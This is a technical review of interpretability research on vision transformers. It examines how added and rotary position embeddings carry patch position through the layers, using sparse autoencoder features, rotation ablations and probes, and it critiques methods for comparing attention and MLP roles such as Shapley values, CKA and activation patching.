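The depth profile showed where to intervene. In a supervised ViT-B with added positions, SSDC had reached 93% of its highest value at the input to block 2, counting from 0. In the rotary models, it started at the floor and had reached 68 to 100% of its highest value by block 4. Differences in training don't explain this contrast. DeiT-III, which uses added positions, and one rotary ViT-B share a training recipe and have the same accuracy (84.6%), yet SSDC at the input to block 0 was 0.57 in DeiT-III and 0.03 in the rotary model.

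*What DINO saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros et al., 2026) found a similar contrast using linear probes on single coordinates of the token vectors. In DINOv2, which adds position embeddings to the tokens, many coordinates tracked left–right position in early layers and fewer in later ones. In DINOv3, which encodes position with rotations, the tracking grew stronger with depth.

To narrow the search to components, Mannes and colleagues ran 512 images through one model of each kind, in normal and shuffled order. They copied the output of one attention layer or MLP from the normal run into the shuffled one and measured how much of the gap in SSDC this closed. In the supervised ViT-B, copying the MLP output of block 0 alone closed 80 to 83% of the gap at the last block. Copying the attention output of block 11 restored nearly all the lost accuracy but little of the structure. In the rotary ViT-B, copying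 the attention output of block 5 closed 45% of the gap measured right after that layer. Zeroing attention in any one of blocks 2, 3 and 4 lowered SSDC at block 4 by about 0.08, so several layers seem to contribute.

A copied output carries image content as well as position, so the researchers repeated the test with outputs from a different photograph. In the supervised ViT-B, SSDC barely changed (from 0.72 to 0.73) while accuracy fell from 48.3% to 0.6%, and they conclude that the restored structure is positional. But neighbouring patches look alike in any unshuffled photograph, so image content could also explain the result. The average output over many images is a better test because it contains no particular picture, and it still gave an SSDC of 0.56. The shuffled run also keeps its position signal, so the gap between the two runs doesn't itself measure position. The patching results are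 best read as a guide to where position might enter, and the later interventions are stronger evidence.

### Twenty features that tile the grid

The output of an attention layer or MLP carries much besides position. To find smaller units, Mannes and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each added-position model on the residual stream entering block 2. Each SAE has 3,840 features, of which 64 are active on a token. For each of the 196 places in the grid, they kept the feature most selective for its row and the one most selective for its column. Row selectivity is a feature's average activation in its strongest row divided by its average over the whole grid. A feature whose activation doesn't depend on position scores 1, and one that is active in only one of the 14 rows scores 14.

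Many places shared a feature, so the search left 20 features in the supervised ViT-B and 18 to 24 in the other three models. In the supervised ViT-B, nine of the ten row features each covered a band of one or two adjacent rows, and nine of the ten column features did the same for columns. Together, these features tile the grid. Shuffling an image's patches did not move the bands.

With no features zeroed, a probe on the SAE's reconstruction identified a patch's exact position 99.7% of the time (99.99% on the original activations). Zeroing the 20 position features lowered this to 22.9%, while zeroing 20 random features left it at 99.1%. Features chosen uniformly at random are a weak control, however, because the typical feature is active on fewer than 0.5% of tokens, while the position features are active on 14 to 31%. Zeroing random sets of features with similar activity to the position features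 also barely affected SSDC or the probe.

The row and column features are largely separate. Zeroing only the row features lowered the R² of a linear readout of the row from 0.99 to 0.51 but hardly changed the column readout. Zeroing the column features lowered the column R² to 0.71 and left the row readout intact. After the full set of features was zeroed, exact position remained hard to decode in every later block of all four models, as expected if no later block supplies it again.

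### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of an activation x leaves an error e:

$$x=\hat{x}+e$$

Editing the features and passing only the result to the next block also deletes the error e. The fall to 22.9% in the experiment above therefore shows that the 20 features hold most of the position information in the reconstruction, but it doesn't show whether e holds any.

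Mannes and colleagues then zeroed the same features but added the error back. Across the four models, probe accuracy at block 2 rose from 6–28% without the error to 57–93% with it, so the features don't capture all the information about position. SSDC stayed low, at 0.07 to 0.25, which suggests that the error distinguishes positions but doesn't arrange them much like a grid. Even a small amount of position information in the error could be enough to raise the accuracy, since a probe can give a weak signal a large weight.

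These SAEs left 11 to 14% of the variance unexplained, but the size of the error doesn't reveal this problem. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proved that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same sparsity while each preserves a different linear readout better. In the language model GPT-2 small, training SAEs to preserve linear readouts reduced the distortion of those readouts by about 11% with no loss in reconstruction quality. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels and Smith, 2024) found that about half of the error vector in language models can be predicted linearly from the original activation, so the error isn't just random noise.

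Showing that a set of SAE features holds all of a property therefore requires removing those features, adding back the SAE's reconstruction error, and probing the model for the property. Testing the model's output is necessary to support the weaker claim that the features matter to the model.

### Does classification depend on these features?

For that test, the researchers kept the error, so that the unedited model was exactly the original one. Besides zeroing the position features, they swapped them in two ways. One swap gave each patch the features from the patch at the same position in another image, which changes their source but not the position they indicate. The other swapped features between patches of the same image, so that each patch carried another's position. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for the three models that have a classifier. AugReg is a training recipe that relies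 on data augmentation and regularisation, and SAM is the sharpness-aware training method.

| Edit at block 2 | Supervised (%) | AugReg (%) | SAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 78.6 | 81.0 |
| Swap with the same patch of another image | 80.8 | 77.9 | 80.7 |
| Swap between patches of the same image | 56.0 | 53.7 | 49.3 |
| Zero the position features | 61.5 | 56.6 | 65.2 |
| Zero random features of similar activity | 76.6 | 75.3 | 79.1 |

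Scrambling position lowered accuracy by 24 to 31 points more than the swap that preserved it. In one photograph, scrambling the features changed the predicted label from coffee pot to water jug, although no pixel had changed. This is strong evidence that classification depends on the position the features indicate, because both swaps insert real feature values and only one changes the position. The researchers had also chosen the features by where they were active, without regard to their effect on accuracy.

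Removing the added vectors at the input lowered the supervised model's accuracy to 24.9%, compared with 61.5% after zeroing the features, so zeroing the features doesn't remove the whole effect of position. Part of the difference may come from the position information in the error, and part from blocks 0 and 1, which had used the intact vectors before the features were zeroed.

### Switching off rotations

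SAEs worked poorly on the rotary models. In the rotary ViT-B, replacing activations with their reconstruction raised SSDC by up to 0.21, even with no features removed. The most selective features scored at most 3.4, while the selected features in the added-position models averaged 5.2 to 9.8. But rotations allow a cleaner intervention, because setting a pair's angle to zero removes its position signal exactly and leaves the rest of the head's computation in place. This intervention can target a single axis, block or head.

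When the researchers switched off every rotation, SSDC fell below 0.02 and the accuracy of the row and column probes fell to about chance (7.1%) in all four models. The next table shows the block 4 results for two of these models with half of the pairs switched off in every block.

| Pairs without rotation | ViT-B, row probe (%) | ViT-B, column probe (%) | DINOv3, row probe (%) | DINOv3, column probe (%) |
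|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 62.6 | 75.4 | 77.2 |
| 16 row pairs | 7.8 | 63.4 | 8.2 | 70.3 |
| 16 column pairs | 71.7 | 7.8 | 81.7 | 8.3 |
| 16 random pairs | 40.5 | 42.0 | 41.2 | 85.0 |

The architecture guarantees that the row probe fails without the row rotations, because on shuffled images they are the only source of information about rows. The experiment was needed to show that the model can still work out a patch's column without them. This separation of rows from columns also depends on the type of rotation. *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer* (Heo, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which each pair learns its own mixture of row and column angles, so one couldn't switch off a single axis this way.

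A probe can read a patch's absolute row, even though rotations supply only offsets, because the edge of the image provides a reference point. A patch in the top row has no neighbours above it, and attention can detect their absence. At block 4, row and column probes were 95 to 100% accurate for patches at the edge but only 14 to 56% accurate in the interior. Blocking attention to the class token and registers, which have no position, left accuracy at the edge at 72 to 91%. Pawlowsky and colleagues also showed that rotations are enough in principle. They trained a single small attention layer with rotations, and it learned to output the coordinates of every token from a fixed random input. The same layer could not do this without a position signal.

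### Later blocks rebuild position

Because every block applies the rotations, later blocks might make up for their absence earlier. Mannes and colleagues switched all rotations off in blocks 0 to 5, restored them from block 6, and rescaled SSDC so that 0 is the floor and 1 the intact model:

$$\text{normalised SSDC}=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{floor}}{\text{intact}-\text{floor}}$$

By block 11, later blocks had rebuilt 50 to 71% of the structure in the four models.

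To find the heads responsible, the researchers repeated this with the rotations of one head also kept off in blocks 6 to 11. In the rotary ViT-B, losing head 6 lowered accuracy by 5.2 points on the row probe and 0.1 on the column probe. In DINOv3, losing head 2 lowered it by 9.3 points on columns and 0.9 on rows. Most of the important heads mainly affected one axis. The exceptions include the top head of the ViT-S, whose loss had a large effect on SSDC but lowered accuracy on neither probe by more than the measurement noise of about 1.2 points.

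### How a single ablation would have misled

In the rotary ViT-B, the early and late blocks can each make up for much of the loss when the other group's rotations are switched off. Switching off rotations only in blocks 0 to 2 gives an SSDC of 1.02 at block 11, slightly above the intact model, and switching them off only from block 8 onwards gives 0.94. Either test alone would have made the rotations it removed look irrelevant or nearly so. Switching off all the rotations, however, leaves no structure and lowers accuracy from 84.6% to 38.8%. The effect resembles self-repair, except that no component needs to change its role, since every block applies rotations anyway.

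The same problem affects single heads. With the early rotations intact, removing those of head 6 in blocks 6 to 11 lowered the rotary ViT-B's accuracy by only 0.5 points, and doing the same to any other head lowered it by at most 0.54. With the early rotations off, removing head 6's rotations lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, more than for any other head. The result also depends on where the effect is measured. When the researchers removed each head's rotations throughout the otherwise intact network, head 6 ranked eleventh of twelve by its effect on SSDC at block 4 but second by its effect at block 11, because a measurement at block 4 misses the effect of removing rotations in later blocks.

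For each of the three rotary classifiers, Mannes and colleagues chose one head in advance by its effect on SSDC. With the early rotations turned off, removing that head reduced accuracy the most in all three models. If SSDC were uninformative about accuracy, this would happen by chance once in 864 times. However, the margins over the next head were only 0.8 to 1.1 points, and removing the chosen heads from the unmodified models reduced accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2 points. The test therefore shows that these heads help a damaged model recover, but it is weak evidence that an intact model depends on any one of them.

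A ViT-B with both kinds of signal also shows the risk of relying on one measurement. Turning off its rotations cut ImageNet accuracy from 80.5% to 37.4%, but a probe at block 4 recovered exact position slightly better than before (88.6% against 85.1%). SSDC at block 4 was also no lower than in the intact model and collapsed only after block 6, so measuring only at block 4 would have missed the damage.

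### What remains unsettled

Mannes and colleagues trained one SAE per model, so it isn't clear whether another training run would find the same 20 features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) trained five SAEs from different random starting points in each of three settings and matched their features by direction. Removing a feature and removing its match changed the encoder's output in nearly the same way for 12% of pairs at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with half as many features.

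The position features may be more reliable than that, since all four models produced similar bands. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found that single features can differ between runs while the subspace they span stays the same. One run might divide the grid into rows 1–2 and 3–4, and another into rows 2–3 and 4–5. In that case, the features would be meaningful only as a set.

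The features also describe only block 2, and later blocks may represent position differently. According to *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), DINOv2 represents position in many dimensions in its early layers but in only about two in its last ones, which is closer to a pair of coordinates than to a set of bands. The features also don't identify a component, because they describe the residual stream. The patching results point to the MLP of block 0, but nobody has checked whether that MLP writes the bands.

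It is still unknown what the rebuilding heads compute in the rotary models. They attend to nearer patches than the heads that matter most early on do, but this doesn't explain how they recover a row or a column. Each "head" in these experiments is a group of six heads, one in each of blocks 6 to 11, that have the same head number but don't share weights. Masking them one at a time would show which of the six matter.

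All the models are of Base or Small size, and the main results use images of 224 by 224 pixels. Only DeiT-III and the rotary ViT-B share a training recipe, so most differences between the two groups could partly reflect training. Training affects how much position survives. Pawlowsky and colleagues predicted patch coordinates from the output tokens of 11 models on microscope images with no preferred direction. R² was 0.97 for DINOv3 and 0.76 to 0.86 for DINOv2, but only 0.09 for EVA-02, which also uses rotations, and 0.07 for a supervised ViT-B. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that DINOv2 preserves a two-dimensional grid through all its layers, while a supervised ViT collapses it almost to a line by layer 5. Supervision alone doesn't explain the difference, because in the experiments of Mannes and colleagues, a probe at block 11 found the exact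 position for 8% of patches in one supervised ViT-B and for 91% in the one trained with SAM.

Position also affects tasks other than classification. In *Geometry without Position?*, Shi, Birsak and colleagues (2026) switched off DINOv3's position signal, and its average error in matching the two images of a stereo pair rose from 11.7 to 51.9. *INSID3* (2026) removed position from DINOv3's output features and found that this made matching corresponding parts of different objects considerably easier. A patch's position helps when the two images show the same scene from almost the same angle, but it can hinder matching when corresponding parts are in different places, such as a dog's ear at the top left of one photograph and the bottom right of another.

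## What can a comparison of attention with MLPs show about representations?

In the position experiments, patching pointed to an MLP in a model with added position vectors, while in rotary models position information can enter the residual stream only through attention. No single type of layer therefore handles position in all models. Other studies have nevertheless drawn broad conclusions about what attention and MLPs contribute, and these conclusions seem to conflict.

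| Study | Models | Tokens | Site | Measure | Sense of "encode" | Leading component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandelsman and colleagues | CLIP | Class token | Terms of the final sum | Accuracy after averaging terms | Used, direct effects only | Last four attention layers |
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | Supervised ViTs | All | Whole layers | Accuracy after skipping layers | Used, total effects | Attention |
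| Vilas and colleagues | Supervised ViTs | Mostly patch tokens | Layer outputs and weights | Match with class directions | Decodable by the model's own classifier | Late MLPs |
| Odonnat and colleagues | 15 encoders from four families | Average of patch tokens | Eight sites per block | Linear probe accuracy | Decodable by a trained readout | MLP activation |

The results for CLIP and for supervised ViTs are compatible because they concern different tokens. They can both be true if late MLPs write class information to patch tokens and attention then moves it to the class token. The probing result is compatible with both because it concerns the MLP activation, which differs from what the MLP writes to the residual stream.

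The two rows on supervised ViTs seem to conflict. Late MLPs write the vectors that match the classes most closely, yet removing attention layers harms these models' performance more than removing MLPs. Vilas and colleagues offer some evidence that the MLP updates matter. In all their models except the one that averages its patch tokens, the most active neurons of the penultimate MLPs promoted the correct class more often in images that the model classified correctly. But a clear object in the image could make both outcomes more likely. The layer-skipping experiments removed layers at all depths, so the damage may come mostly from early attention layers, which exchange information between patches. Skipping only late layers in the same models, and replacing their outputs with averages instead of zeros, would show whether late MLPs matter less than late attention layers.

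None of the four studies tests whether a component computed the information it holds. That question is harder to answer because attention and MLPs work in sequence.

### Credit for a joint computation

Each MLP's input includes the output of the attention layer before it, so their contributions are not independent. Suppose a model must classify images by whether the leftmost and rightmost patches have the same colour, which they do in half of the images. One head copies the left patch's colour to the class token, and another head in the same layer copies the right patch's colour. The next MLP then compares the two colours, as in the earlier example of two neighbouring patches.

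Replacing either the attention layer's output or the MLP's output with its average reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%. Removing the other layer as well does no further damage. The credit therefore depends entirely on the order:

| Order of removal | Loss credited to attention (points) | Loss credited to the MLP (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, then MLP | 50 | 0 |
| MLP, then attention | 0 | 50 |
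| Average of both orders | 25 | 25 |

Readouts have a similar problem. A linear probe on the class token is at chance after the attention layer and perfect after the MLP, so the MLP alone seems to produce the answer. In the earlier red-spot model, the MLP detected the spot on a patch token before a head moved the result to the class token. The same kind of probe would find the information on the class token only after the head, so attention would seem to produce the answer. Both models need both components, but probing the class token makes the last one appear to be solely responsible.

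A trained video model shows a similar dependence. In *Beyond Head Importance*, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) studied V-JEPA, a self-supervised video transformer with 24 blocks of 16 heads. They replaced the outputs of a random quarter of the heads with averages, trained a new linear probe on the model's output to recognise ten types of action, and repeated this 3,000 times. A head's importance was the average loss of accuracy in the trials that replaced its output. When they zeroed the MLP in one block and estimated importance again, some heads in that block changed rank substantially.

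Part of this reshuffling could be noise, which one could measure by repeating the estimate with the MLP intact. In another, more convincing experiment, Yang and colleagues removed the more important half of all heads and then trained only the MLPs further on the model's original training objective. The probes' accuracy partly recovered, so the value of the remaining heads' output depends on how the MLPs process it.

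### Averaging over orders

The average in the table above is an example of a Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint result among players. With m components and a score v for any set of intact components, the value of component k is

$$\phi_k=\frac{1}{m!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_k^{\pi}\cup\{k\}\big)-v\big(P_k^{\pi}\big)\Big]$$

where π runs over all orders in which one could add the components, and $P_k^\pi$ is the set added before k. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses this formula to divide the prediction of a classifier among the heads of a language model that serve as its inputs.

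According to *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025), the Shapley value is the only way to divide a score among components that has four properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable components get equal shares, a component that never changes the score gets nothing, and a component's share of the sum of two scores is the sum of its shares of each. These properties remove the arbitrary choice of component order, but they don't ensure that the shares describe what each component does.

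In the colour example, attention and the MLP each get 25 points, although one moves information and the other compares it. They would also get 25 points each if either alone were enough for a perfect answer. Shapley values therefore don't distinguish two components that depend on each other from two that duplicate each other. Removing the components singly and together does distinguish them, because removing just one lowers the score by 50 points if both are necessary and leaves it unchanged if they are duplicates.

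The shares also depend on what counts as one component. If we treat the two heads as separate players, each of the three components gets a third of the 50 points. Attention's total then rises from 25 to 33, and the MLP's share falls from 25 to 17. A ViT-B has twelve times as many heads as MLPs, so this choice could decide which type of layer appears to matter more.

The researcher must also decide what replaces a missing component. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022), which assigns Shapley values to image patches instead of components, compares several ways of withholding a patch because the calculation depends on it. Researchers could replace a component's output with zeros, an average or its output from another image, with the same drawbacks as in ablation. Even the 24 attention layers and MLPs of a ViT-B have 16.8 million possible combinations, so researchers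 would have to estimate the values from a sample. Most of the sampled combinations would be damaged versions of the model that never occur in normal use.

Finally, an average over many combinations may not predict the effect of a particular one. Yang and colleagues' importance scores are related to Shapley values but use only groups of one size. Removing the most important quarter of heads lowered accuracy by 34.3 points, while removing the quarter that attends over the shortest distances within a frame lowered it by 43.6 points, although many of those heads were not individually important. These heads may depend on one another across layers, for example if several short steps carry information across the image.

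### Layers of unequal size

An MLP has about twice as many weights as an attention layer, and the two may add vectors of very different lengths. Suppose that skipping an attention layer lowers accuracy by 6 points and skipping an MLP lowers it by 4. The attention layer has 2.4 million weights and adds vectors of length 10, while the MLP has 4.7 million weights and adds vectors of length 2.

| Basis of comparison | Attention | MLP |
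|---|---|---|
| Points lost per layer | 6 | 4 |
| Points lost per million weights | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Points lost per unit of length added | 0.6 | 2 |

The first row is relevant to deleting a layer, and the second to saving memory. The third helps to judge whether a layer matters only because its output is long. None of the rows establishes what an attention or MLP layer encodes.

### Is a component the right unit?

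Earlier results suggest that a layer or head can have several roles and share them with other components, whereas these comparisons all assume that it has one role that it performs by itself. One CLIP neuron responded to both yachts and cabriolets, and in other ViTs several components carried the same feature. A head can also be important for a task without being specific to it. In V-JEPA, removing the quarter of heads that mattered most for recognising actions lowered accuracy by 30.6 points on activities with different instruments and by 31.1 points on the direction of motion. When Yang and colleagues ranked the heads separately for actions and instruments, the two top quarters, of 96 heads each, had 57 heads in common, compared with 24 expected by chance.

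Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, propose a unit that can cross the boundaries between heads: a group of hidden values that influence the output together. Their method, CODEC, first estimates how much each value $h_j$ contributes to an output score y. The simplest estimate is

$$c_j=h_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}$$

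A large value that doesn't influence the output contributes nothing. The researchers mostly used a more elaborate version, which combines gradients from ten steps between a baseline and the actual image. They summed positive and negative contributions separately over tokens, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the positive sums. Each resulting "mode" is a weighted list of values that tend to raise the score of the model's top class on the same images.

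The researchers applied CODEC to three sites in each block of a ViT-B: the residual stream, the MLP activation, and the attention heads' outputs before the output matrix. To test the modes, they picked target classes at random and found the mode that correlated best with each class. They then removed an increasing share of that mode's most prominent values and compared how much accuracy fell on the target class and on another class. As a baseline, they repeated the test with modes from autoencoders trained on ordinary activations.

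In the later layers, removing contribution modes damaged the target class more selectively than removing activation modes at all three sites. This is partly expected, because a contribution estimates the effect of removing a value. More surprisingly, in the deeper half of the network, removing the residual stream activation modes that correlated best with a class harmed other classes more than that class. Melander and colleagues suggest that some hidden values represent a class while suppressing it, much as inhibitory neurons can suppress the feature they respond to. If so, the class can be decoded from these values, but they affect the answer in the opposite direction to the one expected from the correlation.

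CODEC had the strongest effects in the residual stream, weaker ones in MLPs and the weakest in attention. These differences don't show how much each type of layer encodes, because the residual stream carries the output of all earlier layers, whereas removing an entire MLP or attention layer in one block lowered performance by only about 10%. Removing a mode from either could therefore do little damage. Attention and MLPs are also hard to compare with each other because a head's coordinates, unlike MLP neurons, are defined only up to a rotation, so removing a few of them may remove parts of several features.

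The MLP modes had nearly the largest possible effect around layer 10 of 12 but almost none in the last layer, where they still correlated well with the classes. Melander and colleagues suggest that the most influential information may have moved into the residual stream by then. The architecture may also explain the drop, because the last MLP's additions to patch tokens can't reach a classifier that reads only the class token. The late peak agrees with the results of Vilas and colleagues.

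Melander and colleagues also asked whether single heads specialise. They added up the contributions within each of the 12 heads and measured how unevenly the totals $x_i$ were distributed, using the Hoyer index:

$$S=\frac{\sqrt{12}-\sum_i|x_i|\,/\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}{\sqrt{12}-1}$$

The index is 0 if all heads contribute equally and 1 if only one contributes. It was only slightly higher for the real heads than for random groups of the same coordinates, and the paper concludes that heads are "minimally specialized". But the index measures how unequally heads contribute, not whether they contribute different information. If each head contributed the same amount of evidence but from a different feature, such as colour or shape, the index would be 0 even though every head was specialized. The result therefore doesn't contradict the head labels found in CLIP, which is also a different model.

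### Comparing whole representations

Instead of measuring effects, researchers can compare how attention and MLPs represent the same set of images. A common tool is CKA, which Raghu and colleagues used to match patch tokens with pixels. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare layers within and between networks. Let X and Y hold the activations of two sites, with one row per image and the mean of every column set to zero. Linear CKA is

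$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

and ranges from 0 to 1. As *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) explains, it stays the same if one reorders the neurons, rotates the vectors or multiplies them all by the same number. CKA is therefore unaffected if an MLP writes longer vectors than an attention layer but otherwise represents images in the same way.

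However, CKA is sensitive to differences that may not matter to the network. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari et al., 2022) showed that outliers can change CKA, and so can transformations that leave the classes just as easy to separate with a linear classifier. For example, suppose a site has one coordinate, which is −1 for 50 images of dogs and +1 for 50 images of cats. A second site is identical except that one cat has the value 101. A threshold at 0 still separates the animals perfectly at both sites, but CKA between them is only 0.04. Davari and colleagues could also deliberately change the CKA value without much change in the model's behavior.

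*Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) warns that CKA can underestimate the similarity between layers of different types, such as attention and MLPs, and so interprets only changes in the value in such cases. Comparing residual sums before and after an MLP has the opposite problem, because both contain the same earlier vectors and will often look alike whatever the MLP adds. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that high CKA shows only that two layers arrange images similarly, not that one merely copies the other. CKA also needs enough images to give a stable value. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable with 10,000 ImageNet images, while a version that gives more weight to close neighbours needed 30,000.

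CKA can also stay high when a layer loses a property. Suppose site X holds an object's colour with a standard deviation of 10 and the number of objects with a standard deviation of 1, and the two vary independently. CKA between X and a site that holds only colour is above 0.999, so it would hardly change if a layer deleted the number. CKA between X and a site that holds only the number is 0.01, even though a linear probe could recover both properties from X.

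### Simple features take up more room

Unequal variances of this kind arise in trained networks even when the features are equally useful. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained several types of network, including transformers, to compute independent features of an input, each with its own output, so that every feature had the same role in the task. Even after the networks had learned every feature, simple features took up more of the representation than complex ones. How early the network learned a feature and how common it was in the data had similar effects.

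A follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), discusses the causes. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned early keep an advantage. Training a network on the hard feature before the easy one narrowed the gap between them, so the order of learning explains part of the gap, but not all of it. A linear feature also has essentially one natural representation, up to a linear transformation, while a non-linear feature can have several that are not equivalent.

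This affects comparisons between networks as well as within them. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What Shapes Feature Representations?*, found that vision models trained to recognise both an easy and a hard feature had representations most similar to those of models that used only the easy one. A researcher relying on similarity alone might conclude that the models ignored the hard feature.

The same mistake is possible with attention and MLPs. If colour accounts for most of the variance in an attention layer's output and object category accounts for most of it in an MLP's output, the attention layer may still supply category information that the model needs. Methods that look for the largest variations, such as principal component analysis and TextSpan, share this bias. A head that TextSpan labels "colours" could also carry a count that ranks low on its list only because it accounts for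 little of the variance.

### Finding a site and editing it

Changing a layer's weights and checking whether the model's answer changes accordingly may not show what the layer stores. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) located facts in language models by restoring clean activations after noise had corrupted the input. They then edited the weights of MLPs at different depths to replace each fact. The localisation results did not show which MLP would be best to edit. In one variant of the task they were related to editing success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

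The mismatch makes sense because locating information by restoring activations tests where it passes through the network on a given input, while editing tests where changing the weights can override the answer. In the red-spot model, reversing the output matrix of the head in block 9 would make the model act as if the spot had the opposite meaning, even though the MLP in block 5 detects the spot. Changing the final classifier would work too. The success or failure of an edit therefore doesn't show whether the edited layer stored the information.

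In the vision model V-JEPA, further training of the MLPs repaired part of the damage from removing attention heads, so the best place to repair a function may not be where it was lost.

### Does attention gather while MLPs compose?

Chereddy (2026), in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, condenses the division of labour into a slogan. The evidence comes from a 12-layer video transformer and two videos of bowling, one in which the ball hits the pins and one in which it rolls into the gutter. The model correctly labels both as "bowling". Chereddy copied the output of one attention layer or MLP at a time from the first video's run into the second's and measured how much the activations changed in layer 11, the last layer. The score divides the length of this change, $\Delta_{patch}$, by the length of the original difference between the two videos, $\Delta$, and is negative if the change points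 away from that difference:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\lVert\Delta_{patch}\rVert}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\Delta_{patch}\cdot\Delta)$$

| Layer | Attention (%) | MLP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.4 | 60.2 |
| 5 | 50.2 | 57.5 |
| 6 | 43.6 | 49.1 |
| 7 | 40.4 | 42.6 |
| 8 | 37.7 | 42.1 |
| 9 | 44.4 | 58.7 |
| 10 | 47.6 | 43.4 |

MLPs had a larger effect than attention in six of the seven layers, but their average lead over all seven was only five points. Chereddy infers that attention supplies evidence and MLPs turn it into the concept of success. The numbers don't support such different roles, because they measure only the size of an effect, and a component can have a large effect by moving information, by transforming it or just by writing long vectors.

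The score can also count changes that are mostly unrelated to the original difference. Suppose the original difference is (10, 0) and a patch changes the activations by (1, 5). The change has a length of 5.1, so the score is 51%, although the patch restored only a tenth of the difference. Projecting the change onto the original difference would avoid this.

An MLP's output depends partly on the output of the attention layer just before it, so copying the MLP's output may also transfer some of what that attention layer computed. This might give MLPs an advantage within each layer. It is probably not the whole explanation, because the next attention layer comes after the MLP yet scored lower in five of six cases.

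With only two videos, the experiment can't separate the outcome from anything else that differs between them. A linear probe separated the videos perfectly from the first layer, which Chereddy rightly treats as a sign that the probe had picked up superficial differences. Chereddy also acknowledges that the patching results might depend on details such as background texture. And since the model gives both videos the same label, the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the outcome for anything.

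Part of the slogan is true by design, because only attention can move information between tokens. Yang and colleagues tested whether attention does more than that. They replaced the attention weights of some heads in V-JEPA with fixed averages that depended only on the distance and direction between two tokens. The heads could still collect content from other tokens, but the weights no longer depended on what those tokens contained. For the quarter of heads with the shortest spatial range, this recovered 56% of the accuracy lost by removing them. It recovered 75% for the heads with the shortest range in time, but only 27% for the most important quarter. Gathering information by relative position therefore describes much of what local heads do, while the most important heads seem to rely more on comparing tokens.

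An equivalent test for MLPs would replace each one with its best linear approximation. The replacement could still pass on and rescale its input, but could not combine two colours into "same" or "different". If a model lost the ability to make such judgements after this change, but kept it when attention used fixed weights, that would directly support the claim that MLPs compose in that task.
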